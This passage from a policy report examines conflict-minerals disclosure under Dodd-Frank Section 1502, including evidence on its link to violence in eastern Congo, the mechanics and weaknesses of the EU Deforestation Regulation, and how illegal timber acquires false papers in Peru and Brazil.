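EU lawmakers left open whether national authorities should be able to penalise importers who persistently fail to comply. They told the Commission to consider this when it reviews the regulation, first by January 2023 and then every three years. Until authorities have that power, the European rule, like the American one, relies heavily on reputation, although it requires outside audits of most importers.

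### Why smelters are the choke point

A Congolese official told GAO that the country has an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 mines producing the four minerals. At the other end of the chain, more than 1,000 companies file reports with the SEC, and one of them may have around 1,000 suppliers. A limited number of smelters and refiners operate between the mines and the manufacturers.

Auditing smelters greatly reduces the work of checking. Suppose there are 4,500 mines, 300 smelters and 1,000 manufacturers. If every manufacturer investigated every mine, they would carry out 4.5 million investigations. If auditors visited each smelter once and shared the results, they would make 300 visits. Each visit would be a bigger job, because the auditor would have to examine how the smelter checks the mines that supply it, but manufacturers would no longer repeat one another's work.

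The smelter is also the last firm that handles ore instead of metal. Ore from one mine can travel in its own sealed and tagged bags, but once a smelter melts it with other ore, nobody can separate the two.

A single smelter can have great power over a mining region. Malaysia Smelting Corporation used to buy up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018, *More legislation, more violence?*). When it stopped buying from the country, most of the region's legal tin market disappeared.

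American law does not directly regulate a smelter that does not report to the SEC. A manufacturer can threaten to drop a supplier that uses a suspect smelter, but that supplier may be several tiers away, and finding a replacement can be slow and expensive. Some smelters have withdrawn from audit programmes. People in the industry told GAO that these smelters argue that the SEC's rule does not cover many of their direct customers.

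### What companies reported

In 2014, the first year of reporting, 1,321 companies filed. The number fell every year to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market may account for some of the fall. Industry sources also told GAO that some companies think the SEC is unlikely to punish them for not filing.

GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 2023 filings, so its estimates are accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Of the companies that made a country-of-origin inquiry, 63 percent reported a preliminary finding: 47 percent said their metals might have come from the DRC or its neighbours, 15 percent said the metals came from elsewhere, and 1 percent said they used only scrap or recycled metal. Another 33 percent could not tell. The share with a preliminary finding was 14 points higher than in 2015, and the increase came from companies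 that said their metals might have come from the region.

Of the companies that carried out due diligence, 62 percent still could not tell whether their metals came from the region, another 33 percent said the metals might have, and none could rule the region out.

The way companies collect information explains much of this. About 95 percent surveyed their suppliers, nearly all using the same standard form, on which suppliers list the smelters they use. Some suppliers do not answer. Others list the smelters behind everything they sell, including parts the company never bought. The company can compare the listed smelters with those that have passed an audit, but smelters treat the countries they buy from as a trade secret. Some audit programmes therefore publish only a combined list of countries for all their smelters.

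A phone maker might learn that its supply chain includes 150 smelters, that most have passed an audit, and that some buy Rwandan ore. It still can't tell whether the tantalum in its capacitors came from Rwanda, so it can honestly answer the required question about origin with "may have come from the region."

Only 15 percent of the companies that did due diligence said they could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of that 15 percent said the minerals had not. This is weak evidence that their supply chains were clean, because a company that found a link to armed groups would have reason to drop the supplier or report that it was unsure. Seven of the 1,017 companies filed an independent audit.

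The rule has had some benefits that these figures don't measure. Industry representatives told GAO that it had made companies map their supply chains and put pressure on suppliers. In 2023, 42 companies also reported on cobalt, which the rule does not cover.

### Buyers left before anyone filed

The largest reaction to Section 1502 came years before the first filings. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. In September the Congolese president, Joseph Kabila, banned artisanal mining (mining with hand tools and little machinery) in three eastern provinces. The ban lasted until March 2011.

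By then, two coalitions of electronics companies, whose members included Apple, HP, Dell, Microsoft, Motorola and Nokia, had announced that they would buy only from smelters that could prove their minerals did not fund the conflict. Few smelters could prove that about Congolese ore, so they bought elsewhere. This was easy for most of them because the DRC supplied about 15 percent of the world's coltan, the ore of tantalum, and only a tiny share of its tin, tungsten and gold.

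Stoop and colleagues call the result a de facto embargo. Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten (3T) ores dropped sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling could explain part of the drop, but satellite images also showed that forest clearing slowed around 3T mines and not around gold mines. Some Chinese buyers kept buying 3T ore at a large discount.

The embargo hurt people who had nothing to do with armed groups. Up to 16 percent of the Congolese population depended on artisanal mining, and researchers broadly agree that incomes in the mining areas fell immediately. Supporters of Section 1502 considered this harm acceptable if armed groups grew weaker.

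### What happened to the fighting

Economists have tested whether armed groups did grow weaker, mostly by comparing changes over time, as Binzel and colleagues did for diamonds. They divide eastern Congo into territories and ask whether violence changed more after July 2010 in the places where the law was likely to bite hardest. A simplified version of the main model is:

violence = territory effect + month effect + a × treated + b × (treated × gold mines) + c × (treated × 3T mines) + controls

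"Treated" equals 1 in an affected territory after the law passed and 0 otherwise. The territory and month effects remove lasting local differences and region-wide events, as in the diamond study. *a* is the general effect of the law, while *b* and *c* measure how that effect changes with each additional gold or 3T mine. The controls include rainfall, earlier violence nearby and mineral prices. Prices roughly tripled between 2004 and 2015, which made mines more worth fighting over.

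Parker and Vadheim's *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017) was the first such study and covered 659 mining sites from 2004 to 2012. According to Stoop and colleagues' summary, the law raised the probability of looting by at least 143 percent and made battles more likely in territories with gold.

Parker and Vadheim's explanation is based on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A "stationary bandit" who controls one place for years has a reason to tax people lightly enough that they keep working. A militia at a tin mine may be such a bandit. If nobody buys the tin, the militia earns more by robbing villages, or by moving to a gold mine and fighting whoever already holds it.

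Stoop and colleagues repeated the test with 2,282 sites, because survey teams had since reached many mines that were too remote or dangerous to visit earlier. They also extended it to 2015. This table gives the change in the monthly probability of each kind of event in an affected territory with an average number of mines:

| Event | Share of months before the law | 659 sites, to 2012 | 2,282 sites, to 2012 | 2,282 sites, to 2015 |
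|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looting | 3.7% | +127% | +89% | No significant change |
| Battles | 12.7% | +34% | +42% | +46% |
| Violence against civilians | 11.9% | +62% | +52% | No significant change |
| Riots | 1.8% | +250% | +200% | +233% |

The very large increases in riots were from a very low base. The results for battles and riots through 2015 are only weakly significant, so the law's general effect had become less certain by then.

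The effect of gold lasted longer. Up to 2015, every ten additional gold mines in an affected territory raised the monthly probability of a battle by 1.2 percentage points. For the average affected territory, which had 46.8 gold mines, that is an increase of about 5.6 points, or 44 percent of the level before the law. The corresponding increases were 51 percent for looting and 28 percent for violence against civilians. Looting fell slightly with each additional 3T mine, but that result was weak and appeared in only one version of the model.

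Bloem (2023), in *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, argues that comparing territories within the DRC can understate the damage. If armed men move from an affected territory into an unaffected one, violence rises in the comparison group too. He instead studied the DRC and all the countries around it. A working-paper version reports no evidence that conflict fell across the region. GAO summarises the 2023 results as a rough doubling of the probability of conflict in the DRC up to 2016.

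Bloem also found signs that fewer people worked at 3T mines, and suggested that jobless miners had more reason to join armed groups. Job losses could well explain some of the early violence and perhaps the riots. They fit the long-run pattern less well, because they should have raised violence most around 3T mines, but the lasting increase was around gold mines.

GAO extended the comparison furthest, covering 90 territories and cities from July 2004 to December 2022. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence. In affected territories with an average number of gold mines, the likelihood of a violent event in a given month rose by 69 percent and the likelihood of a battle by 102 percent. The law's general effect was an increase in violent events that was only weakly significant, which GAO treats as no effect. GAO found no consistent effect around 3T mines.

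One of GAO's checks calls for more caution because its text and coefficients conflict. GAO sorted territories by their number of 3T mines and reported that violent events had become more likely in those with the fewest and the most. But the coefficients for both groups are negative, which would mean that having 3T mines was associated with less violence after the law. The gold result does not depend on this check.

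GAO also tested eight neighbouring countries. It compared each one with a weighted mix of other poor countries with a similar history of violence, and checked whether the two diverged after July 2010. The neighbours diverged no more than countries the law did not cover.

### Objections to the studies

The SEC's first objection to GAO's method was that it blamed the SEC's disclosure rule for the effects of all of Section 1502. The SEC only finished the rule in 2012, and companies first filed reports in 2014. GAO replied that companies and governments had acted as soon as the law passed. That is true, but it means GAO measured everything that followed the law, including the embargo and Kabila's ban, and did not isolate the effect of filing reports.

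GAO's staff regard Kabila's ban as a response to the American law. Some scholars cited by Stoop and colleagues think he mainly wanted control over unregistered miners, many of whom were digging on land licensed to industrial companies. If those scholars are right, some of the early violence resulted from his own mining policy. But the ban lasted only six months, so it is a poor explanation for an effect that lasted until 2022.

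A rebellion that would have happened without the law could also distort the comparison. M23, an armed group that reportedly has Rwandan support, captured the capital of North Kivu in 2012. All of North Kivu counts as affected territory, so M23's campaign raises measured violence in the affected group whether or not the law caused it. This is a serious problem for estimates of the law's general effect, but less so for the gold result, which comes from comparing affected territories that have many gold mines with those that have few.

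The SEC also questioned the data on violence. All these studies use ACLED, a database of conflict events drawn from news reports and local observers. One local project, the Kivu Security Tracker, supplied 6 percent of ACLED's reports of violent events in eastern Congo in 2017 and 38 percent in 2018, so violence could seem to rise because more people were recording it. The gold result held when GAO removed the events that only the tracker had reported, and again when it instead dropped all data after 2016. A comparison with villagers' memories suggested that ACLED had missed violence in 2010 and 2011, which would make the increase look smaller than it was.

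After these exchanges GAO softened its wording and now writes that the rule "was associated with" a spread of violence. Four members of its team later concluded in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) that the law contributed to the spread of conflict across gold areas, which is a stronger claim. The paper uses the same data and nearly the same model as GAO's analysis, so it adds little independent support.

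Rockmore and colleagues also reject a 2024 study by Baik and colleagues, which found that violence rose in gold areas but fell in 3T areas. Baik's team treated 2014 as the start of the policy and used data from 2010 to 2019, so they had no data from before the law. Rockmore and colleagues think this makes it unsafe to conclude that the policy caused the changes, and they see no jump in violence in 2014.

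But the two teams may be answering different questions. A study that starts in 2010 measures whether the region was better off than before Congress acted, while one that starts in 2014 measures whether things improved once reporting and tracing replaced a blanket boycott. Violence around 3T mines could have fallen after 2014 without dropping below its level before the law.

### Fewer armed men at 3T mines

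Other evidence favours the law's supporters. A State Department cable from 2017 reported that due diligence and tracing schemes had led to reforms that reduced armed groups' presence around 3T mines, though conflict had not decreased around gold mines. The UN's Group of Experts on the DRC, which monitors armed groups' finances, found that the groups had fewer chances to profit from 3T mining as the schemes spread. A 2020 study of mining communities found that households in areas with the schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers.

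IPIS, whose teams have mapped about 2,800 mines in eastern Congo, reported in 2023 that armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 55 percent of artisanal gold sites and 35 percent of 3T sites. Tracing may explain some of the gap, but gold is more attractive to armed men in any case, and some 3T mines became safer because industrial companies took them over and brought in guards.

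Even the lower figure is high for a trade that has had tracing schemes for more than a decade. The gains can also be lost. In December 2023 the UN experts reported that due diligence had collapsed in the part of North Kivu that includes the Rubaya coltan mines, where armed groups were again interfering widely.

### How both findings can be true

Suppose a militia lives on the fees it charges at a tin mine. Buyers start asking for proof that no armed group is present, so the ore becomes hard to sell and the militia leaves. It moves to a gold field 50 kilometres away, where another group already collects fees, and the two fight for control. A survey team that finds no armed men at the tin mine records a success, even though an economist counting battles would record an additional one.

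The mine surveys record who is present at a particular mine, while the economists measure fighting across a whole territory, which may contain both tin and gold. A policy can therefore remove armed men from the mines it covers without making the region safer, if those men can earn a living nearby.

Gold is easy to trade outside these controls. Someone can carry $100,000 worth of it in a pocket, while tin ore of the same value weighs several tonnes and still needs a large smelter. Artisanal gold miners can separate the metal from the rock themselves, which leaves less evidence of where it came from. Most Congolese gold also goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, beyond the reach of the SEC's rule. The law covers gold, but in practice it mostly restricted the trade in tin, tantalum and tungsten.

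Smuggling gold also saves money. In 2021 IMPACT estimated that legally exporting artisanal gold from the DRC cost 12 or 19 percent of its value, depending on the province. A trader who takes $100,000 of gold across the border to Uganda or Rwanda without papers could avoid up to $19,000 in costs, minus whatever he pays in bribes and taxes there. Disclosure rules for manufacturers do not reduce that saving.

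### What a disclosure rule could have achieved

Experts on the DRC told GAO that they would not expect the rule alone to reduce violence much, even if it had cut off all the mineral money. In their view, most armed groups form over grievances such as land, ethnic hostility and bad government, and minerals help sustain them. In 2014, 70 academics and other experts similarly argued in an open letter that the campaign against conflict minerals misunderstood how minerals and conflict were related.

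Armed groups also make money by taxing farmers, charging for passage at roadblocks, kidnapping people for ransom, and trading in timber, charcoal and cannabis. The UN experts estimated in 2022 that M23 earned about $27,000 a month from people carrying goods through a single border crossing.

Campaigners can fairly reply that armed groups still need money to feed and arm their fighters, whatever their reasons for forming. This argument is stronger for a small militia that depends on one mine than for M23. US State Department officials told GAO that M23 would fail without Rwanda's support, and a tantalum buyer's questions to its suppliers are unlikely to affect that support.

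## Tying a product to a plot of land: the EU Deforestation Regulation

Under Section 1502, a phone maker can report every year that it could not find out where its metal came from and still sell its phones. The EU Deforestation Regulation, by contrast, bars a company from selling cocoa in the EU if it can't identify the land where the cocoa grew, even if there is no evidence of wrongdoing. The duties on large and medium firms begin on 30 December 2026, so nobody has yet measured the law's effect on forests. The evidence so far consists of forecasts and of what governments and companies have done to prepare.

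### One shipment of cocoa

Suppose a Dutch company wants to import 20 tonnes of cocoa beans from a cooperative in Côte d'Ivoire. It first needs the location of every plot where the beans grew. The European Forest Institute's *Unpacking the geolocation requirements under the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) explains that a plot is a single piece of land with an unbroken border, so a farmer with two separate fields has two plots. One point is enough for a plot of up to four hectares. A larger plot requires a polygon, a series of points that traces the boundary.

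The company must then establish that nobody has turned forest into farmland on those plots since 31 December 2020. A farm cleared in 2019 would pass this test. Land generally counts as forest if it covers more than half a hectare, has trees over five metres tall whose canopy shades more than 10 percent of the ground, and is not mainly farmland. Wood must also come from land where the forest has not been degraded since that date, according to the European Parliament's summary. A company that fells natural forest and replants it as a plantation would fail this second test, although the land still has trees.

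The importer must also show that production complied with the relevant laws of Côte d'Ivoire. This test extends to labour standards, human rights and child labour, whereas the Lacey Act covers a fairly short list of offences involving plants. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (4 May 2026) explains that importers may start with public reports and country ratings, and need to collect detailed evidence only where those point to a higher risk.

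The importer then assesses the risk, considering, for instance, how much forest the region is losing, how many traders handled the beans and whether any of them mixed in beans of unknown origin. It may go ahead only if the risk is negligible. Otherwise it has to reduce the risk first, perhaps by sending someone to the farms or dropping a supplier.

The importer then files a due diligence statement with the quantity, the country and the plots, and by doing so takes legal responsibility for the beans. The EU information system returns a reference number without an official having to approve the statement, so the number proves only that somebody filed one. A single statement can cover many shipments.

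Dutch customs must have the number before it releases the beans, and Matheson warns that missing information can delay clearance. If the authorities have picked the shipment for a check, customs holds it. The electronic link between national customs systems and the information system is not due until December 2029.

### Who files and who only keeps records

As first passed, the regulation would have made almost every large firm in the chain file a statement, including the chocolate maker and the supermarket. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), the amendment of December 2025, leaves that duty with the first seller or exporter and requires much less of later firms.

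The chocolate maker that buys from the Dutch importer must keep the reference numbers for five years, along with the contact details of its suppliers and business customers. The supermarket keeps only the contact details. Large firms further down the chain must also register in the information system. An inspector would therefore have to trace a chocolate bar back from the supermarket to the manufacturer and then to the importer to find the number.

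On the Commission's reading, even the chocolate maker's duty does not require it to ask for a reference number. If none arrives, it may presume in good faith that its supplier was not the first seller. This probably matters little for imported beans, because customs will already have asked for the number. But wood cut inside the EU does not go through customs, so a sawmill that receives no number may never learn that the logger failed to file.

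Any firm must tell the authorities if it learns that its goods may break the rules. A large firm that receives a "substantiated concern", such as a documented complaint from a campaign group, must also verify that someone carried out due diligence. It may not sell the goods unless the risk turns out to be negligible.

The amendment also set lighter rules for small producers in low-risk countries who sell their own crops or timber directly on the EU market, or export them. A Finnish forest owner, for example, files one declaration, which can remain valid for years, and passes its number on with the wood. The declaration includes an estimated annual quantity, and the owner can give a postal address instead of coordinates if it clearly identifies the land. If a national database already holds the information, the owner does not have to file.

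Most cocoa farmers get little from this. Côte d'Ivoire is not classed as low-risk, and its growers sell to cooperatives. They file nothing themselves, but the importer cannot use their beans without the coordinates of their land, so someone still has to map it.

### What the coordinates can show

Coordinates let an official compare a plot with satellite images. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has produced a map of the world's forests in 2020 at a resolution of 10 metres, so a one-hectare farm covers about 100 squares on it. If the map shows forest inside the farm's boundary and later images show cocoa, the farm has probably failed the test.

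A single point is much less informative than a boundary because it doesn't show how far the farm extends. Suppose a farmer has one old hectare of cocoa and cleared the hectare next to it in 2022. If he records a point in the old half, the official sees land without forest in 2020 and can't tell that the farm includes the new clearing. The forest map can also be wrong. Cocoa often grows under taller shade trees, which can look like forest from above, so an honest farmer might have to prove that his land was already a farm in 2020.

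Only the records kept by the farmer, the cooperative and the traders connect the beans to the plot, because even a perfect map cannot show where the beans were grown.

Suppose the statement names a single 10-hectare farm as the source of all 20 tonnes, and that cocoa in the area yields about half a tonne per hectare a year. Volume reconciliation works for land as it does for a sawmill. If A is the area and y the annual yield per hectare, a year's harvest Q is plausible only if

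Q ≤ A × y = 10 × 0.5 = 5 tonnes.

At least 15 of the 20 tonnes must have come from somewhere else, possibly from newly cleared land. The satellite comparison would miss this, because nobody has cut down trees on the named farm. An official would catch it only by comparing the quantity with the farm's area.

A more careful cheat could get past that check too. He could list ten clean farms of this size, which together can grow 50 tonnes, and still fill the sacks with beans from a clearing he leaves off the list. A long list is not suspicious in itself, because an importer of mixed beans has to name every plot that could have contributed.

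Four importers could also each name the same farm as the source of 5 tonnes when it grows only 5 tonnes in total. Each statement would look reasonable alone, but the information system holds all four, so an official could add them up and find 20 tonnes attributed to the farm. However, a farm can properly appear in statements for shipments to which it contributed little or nothing, so a high total would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove fraud.

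The test is also looser for small farms. A farm recorded as a point could be any size up to four hectares, so a one-hectare farm that grows half a tonne could pass as the source of two tonnes.

### Checks and penalties

The Commission assigns each country a risk class, which determines how many firms the national authorities must check each year. The amended regulation sets these minimum rates:

| Risk class of the producing country | Firms checked each year | Average gap between checks if chosen at random |
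|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 percent | 100 years |
| Standard | 3 percent | 33 years |
| High | 9 percent, plus 9 percent of the quantity of each product | 11 years |

Authorities must meet the rates separately for each commodity, so a country can't make up for unchecked cocoa importers by visiting more timber firms. They must also choose firms by risk, so an importer that looks suspicious should expect a visit much sooner than the table indicates.

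The high-risk rate will rarely apply. In its first list, from May 2025, the Commission put only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia in that class, and the EU already bans timber from Russia and Belarus. Côte d'Ivoire is in the standard class.

An importer counts as checked once officials have examined its due diligence system and its records for a specific product. If they have doubts about the documents, officials may go further, for instance by inspecting the goods, commissioning DNA or chemical tests, or visiting a farm abroad if that country agrees. An authority could therefore meet its quota without inspecting any goods, much as authorities under the Timber Regulation could report many checks and learn little from them.

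Each member state decides its own penalties within limits set by the European Union. The maximum fine for a company must be at least 4 percent of its annual turnover in the EU, and higher if necessary to exceed what it gained, though a court can impose a smaller fine. According to tv3.lt, authorities can also confiscate the goods and the revenue from selling them, and a firm can temporarily lose access to public contracts and funding.

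A company with €50 million of EU turnover would face a maximum fine of at least €2 million. If the maximum were €2 million, the company had a 3 percent chance of being checked each year, and every check uncovered the offence, the expected fine would be at most about €60,000 a year. The deterrent is weaker if inspectors only read documents and miss well-made false ones.

### Two postponements

The regulation was due to apply from 30 December 2024. That December, after businesses and other governments complained that they weren't ready, Parliament and the Council postponed it by a year to give companies and public authorities more time to prepare.

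A second postponement followed a year later because new projections of traffic on the information system were far higher than expected. In October 2025 the Commission proposed reducing the number of filings to keep the system from failing. Much of the traffic would have come from firms further down the chain filing for goods that already had a statement. Parliament and the Council also cited the regulatory burden on European companies and the need to give producing countries time to prepare.

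The two delays did not change the 2020 cut-off date. Farmers who cleared forest in 2022 gained two more years of sales to Europe, but the land they cleared will still be ineligible afterwards. In May 2026 the Commission declined to propose further changes to the basic law, which the law firm Hogan Lovells took as a signal that there would be no third delay.

### The forecast costs and benefits

The Commission's May 2026 report estimates yearly compliance costs at €8.1 billion under the law as passed in 2023 and €2.0 billion after all the changes, a cut of about 75 percent. These figures come from a model, since no company has yet had to comply. The model multiplies the number of firms by an assumed yearly cost for each: €10,000 for most firms, half that for importers buying from low-risk countries, and €500 for small producers. The original impact assessment gave a range of €1,000 to €15,000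 for the €10,000 figure.

Much of the saving comes from moving firms into cheaper categories or out of the law. In the model, the share of importers buying from low-risk countries rises from 20 to 51 percent. Changes to the product list reduce the number of importers covered from 352,000 to 275,000. A small producer's yearly cost falls from €500 to €25, assuming the producer updates the single declaration only once every 20 years. Costs for firms later in the chain fall to 5 percent of the original, before further reductions.

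The company importing Ivorian cocoa benefits much less. It can now file one statement a year instead of an average of 42, but reporting makes up only about 11 percent of its costs, and the other large savings don't apply to it. Its bill in the model therefore falls by 10.7 percent, from €10,000 to about €8,900. The total also leaves out one-off costs such as new software and training, and the cost of mapping farms for growers who don't sell directly to the EU.

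On the benefit side, the Commission forecasts that the regulation will avoid 208,000 hectares of deforestation and 49 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year. It values a hectare of forest at €10,000 a year and a tonne of carbon dioxide at €100:

208,000 × €10,000 + 49,000,000 × €100 ≈ €7.0 billion.

This figure assumes that the law works completely, because the Commission estimated how much deforestation lies behind the EU's imports and domestic production and counted all of it as avoided. According to an earlier forecast, reported in EUR-Lex's *Fighting deforestation and forest degradation*, the EU would cause almost 250,000 hectares of deforestation a year by 2030 without the law.

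Even so, at a cost of €2.0 billion, the law breaks even if it prevents a little under 30 percent of that deforestation. At the original €8.1 billion, its costs would have exceeded its benefits on these values even if it had prevented all of it. The calculation probably undervalues each hectare, though, because it counts only one year of the services that a surviving forest keeps providing.

### How ready countries and companies are

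Producing countries have done a lot to prepare. The Commission cites a count by the research group Forest Trends that found more than 60 government initiatives linked to the regulation in at least 25 countries by February 2026. Ghana is mapping cocoa farms and connecting farmers' registrations to export data, and Honduras has shipped fully traceable coffee that included smallholders' crops. These examples show that small farms can be traced, but the number of initiatives is weak evidence of how much of a country's crop they cover.

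Some EU countries were not ready a few weeks before the deadline. Romania already tracks its timber electronically, but the upgrade to connect its system to the EU's was still passing between ministries in November, according to Monitorul de Suceava's *Aplicație gratuită, dezvoltată de ASFOR pentru a evita blocarea activității forestierilor* (2026). The foresters' association built its own tool that takes a plot's location from the national system and prepares the EU statement. Logging firms began testing it on 31 October. In Ireland, the bill setting out penalties was still a draft when Matheson reviewed it on 2 December.

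### The cost to small farmers

Visiting a farm to record its location costs about the same whether it grows half a tonne of cocoa or fifty. A €20 visit would cost €40 per tonne on the small farm and €0.40 on the large one. Importers therefore have a reason to drop small growers, who also tend to have weaker proof that they own their land.

Supporters of the regulation can reply that mapping is largely a one-time cost, that a single point is enough for most small farms, and that governments or donors can pay for it. The EU and its member states already fund such work. This argument is strong where a public system exists, as in Ghana, but weak for a farmer whose government has done nothing. The law will not provide early evidence of whether buyers have dropped small farms, because the required review of its effect on smallholders is not due until June 2030.

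### Selling the rest elsewhere

Suppose a cooperative collects 60 tonnes of cocoa from old farms and 40 tonnes from recent clearings, and has always sold 60 tonnes to Europe and 40 to other buyers. It can now send the old farms' beans to Europe and the rest elsewhere. Every importer complies with the law, but this saves no forest. The Commission's method would still count the deforestation linked to the EU's earlier purchases as avoided.

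As with timber, the regulation's effect depends largely on whether other buyers will take goods that the EU won't. Europe buys a large part of West Africa's cocoa, so a region with many new farms may struggle to find other buyers. Soy is easier to redirect because China buys far more of it than the EU does. National tracing systems could also help if other importing countries started to use them. But the seven commodities drove more than 4 million hectares of deforestation a year between 2015 and 2020, and even if the regulation achieved everything the Commission forecast, it would prevent only about 5 percent of that.

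### Routing through low-risk countries

An importer buying from a low-risk country must still collect coordinates, but it can skip the risk assessment unless it learns of a problem, and the minimum rate of checks falls from 3 percent to 1 percent. A smuggler who takes beans into a low-risk country and sells them as local crop therefore gets an easier procedure as well as a new origin. The smuggler needs a cooperative there to supply the coordinates of farms that comply with the regulation.

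The law partly protects against this by requiring importers to consider, before using the simplified procedure, whether goods of unknown origin could have entered their supply chain. Authorities must also take the risk of circumvention into account when they choose firms to check. An importer that knows its supplier buys near the border of a riskier country should not rely on the simplified procedure without looking further.

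Detecting smuggling depends largely on whether officials add up the quantities. If a low-risk country that normally exports 100,000 tonnes of cocoa suddenly exports 140,000, with no new farms to explain it, the figures would point to smuggling, as they did for diamonds in the Republic of Congo. But a few hundred extra tonnes would be indistinguishable from the normal variation between harvests.

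## How forbidden goods acquire lawful papers

Launderers usually want genuine papers, so most laundering needs a cooperative partner or a false story about the goods. For example, a smuggler who passes off cocoa as a low-risk country's crop needs a cooperative there to supply the coordinates of real farms. The Central African diamonds that Belgium seized in 2014 had false certificates, which are easier to expose because the issuing office can confirm that it never issued the number. When the number is real, an inspector has to show that the goods are not the ones the certificate covers.

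The false identity can enter at four points:

- A producer overstates what a forest or mine yields, and gets papers for goods that do not exist.
- A trader puts genuine labels on goods that someone has smuggled in.
- A dealer or factory in another country repacks or processes the goods, and they leave with a new origin.
- An official knowingly issues valid papers for goods that do not qualify.

One consignment can pass through several of these. Smuggled ore, for instance, needs labels, and a corrupt official is a convenient source of them.

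### Peru's missing stumps

Peru grants companies logging concessions, which are contracts of up to forty years over tracts of public forest. *Logging Concessions Enable Illegal Logging Crisis in the Peruvian Amazon* (Finer, Jenkins and colleagues, 2014) describes how the paperwork is supposed to keep loggers inside their concessions. Each year the company picks one parcel, generally of 400 to 500 hectares, and submits a plan listing the species, expected volume and GPS position of every tree it means to cut. Once officials approve the plan, the company can move that much timber. Every load travels with a transport permit, and officials deduct its volume from the parcel's approved total.

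Suppose a company's logging plan lists fifty cedars that do not exist. Officials approve the plan and credit the company's account with fifty cedars' worth of timber. The company then fells fifty real cedars in a national park, loads them onto a truck and fills in permits that name its concession as the source. Police who stop the truck will find that the species and volume match the permits.

Peru's forest inspection agency, OSINFOR, can catch this because the plans contain coordinates. After the harvest, its inspectors walk to a sample of the listed positions, where they should find a fresh stump for each tree the company claims to have felled. Hill (2014), in *Illegal Logging "Plagues" the Peruvian Amazon, Says New Research*, reports that trees that did not exist at their stated position were "one of the most commonly cited problems".

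*Illegal logging widespread in Peru, says study* (2014), a news report, describes how Finer and colleagues added up OSINFOR's records. By September 2013 Peru had created 609 concessions, OSINFOR had inspected 388 of them, and the government had revoked 181 licences. The agency suspected major violations at 68.3 percent of the inspected concessions, or about 265. Inspectors may have started with the worst ones, so the share among the rest could be lower. Even if all 221 uninspected concessions were clean, about 44 percent of all concessions would have been suspect.

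The controls failed when officials approved the plan. They generally accepted its list of trees without visiting the forest, and later checks on roads and in ports only compared the timber with papers based on that list. For mahogany and cedar, a trade agreement with the United States required officials to confirm that the trees were there before anyone cut them. Yet many of the violations that Finer and colleagues found involved protected species taken from outside the authorised areas, so this check did not keep illegal timber out either.

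OSINFOR also had a reason not to find too many violations, since it began inside the forest authority and depended on timber revenue. It became more independent in 2008, but by 2019 campaigners were asking foreign donors to help restore that independence, according to Global Witness' *New analysis shows illegal logging of the Peruvian Amazon is continuing*.

Later estimates confirm that the problem lasted, but they do not give a trend because they measure different things. At least 58 percent of the lumber Peru exported in 2016 was of illegal origin, according to figures cited in *Field-Deployable Computer Vision Wood Identification of Peruvian Timbers*. An OSINFOR report cited in MAAP's *Killing of Environmental Defenders in the Peruvian Amazon* put the illegal share of everything harvested in 2021 at over 20 percent, and the share for exports may well have been higher.

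### Brazil's surplus ipê

Brazil has a digital version of the same system. A logging permit creates credits for a volume of each species, and the credits pass with the timber from the forest to the sawmill, the trader and the exporter. False credits are most profitable for ipê, a dense tropical hardwood that sells for the highest price per cubic metre. About 92 percent of ipê is exported, mostly to the EU and the United States.

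In *Fake legal logging in the Brazilian Amazon*, Brancalion, de Almeida and colleagues (2018) compared the timber volumes declared in 427 valid permits, which the state of Pará issued from 2012 to 2017, with what the forest normally holds. Their baseline was 426 one-hectare plots from RADAM, a Brazilian national survey from the 1970s. The permits strongly overstated the volume of the most valuable species.

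The researchers also checked six licensed areas on the ground. Greenpeace's *Imaginary Trees, Real Destruction* (2018) documents that field teams found ordinary trees listed as ipê, trees recorded as bigger than they were, and recorded trees that did not exist. *Estudo científico aponta fraudes em planos de manejo florestal*, published by the Brazilian news site O Eco, reports that more than 30 percent of the samples had inflated diameters. Overstating the diameter is effective because a trunk's volume grows with the square of its diameter. Recording a 60-centimetre trunk as 75 centimetres multiplies its calculated volume by (75/60)², an increase of about 56 percent, and an inspector who finds the tree in the right place may not measure it.

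Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, since loggers seek out rich stands of forest. Franca, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying timber illegality risk in the Brazilian forest frontier*, tested this explanation on a larger dataset of 1,262 permits and 309,198 transport records for ipê in Pará from 2009 to 2019. The harvest under valid permits averaged 1.8 cubic metres per hectare, compared with 0.7 in field observations. They set a threshold of 2.4 cubic metres per hectare, which only 1 percent of simulated logging areas would exceed if the RADAM plots are a fair guide. Of the valid permits, 28 percent exceeded it. Those permits covered 14 percent of the licensed land and supplied 48 percent of the volume logged under valid permits.

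Franca and colleagues' threshold was lenient towards the loggers because they set it for 19 hectares, while 83 percent of the ipê came from areas larger than 370 hectares. A 19-hectare plot can be unusually rich by luck, or because someone chose it well, but rich and poor patches tend to average out over several hundred hectares. Federal permits for the same species in much the same forest averaged 0.68 cubic metres. There were only 29 of them, and the two levels of government report differently, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the size of the plots.

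At the average figures, 100 hectares of forest hold 70 cubic metres of ipê, but the papers allow the logger to cut 180. The logger can fell the 70, bring 110 more from an Indigenous reserve or a park, and give the sawmill valid credits for all of it. Volume reconciliation at the sawmill will not detect the illegal timber, because the volume recorded as legal input is already false.

Two other weaknesses let timber into the legal supply chain without anyone inventing trees. About 16 percent of the ipê entered on permits that officials had suspended or cancelled, or that had no activation date, because Brazil's licensing records and its credit accounts were poorly connected. A good deal of ipê also entered after the forest stage. Forests in Pará and suppliers in other states delivered a little under 1.2 million cubic metres of ipê logs, but the products bought in Brazil and abroad would have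 required about 2.1 million.

| If sawmills turn this share of a log into boards | Logs needed for the ipê that buyers took | Share with no forest of origin |
|---|---|---|
| 53.9 percent | 1.8 million cubic metres | 37 percent |
| 35 percent | 2.6 million cubic metres | 54 percent |

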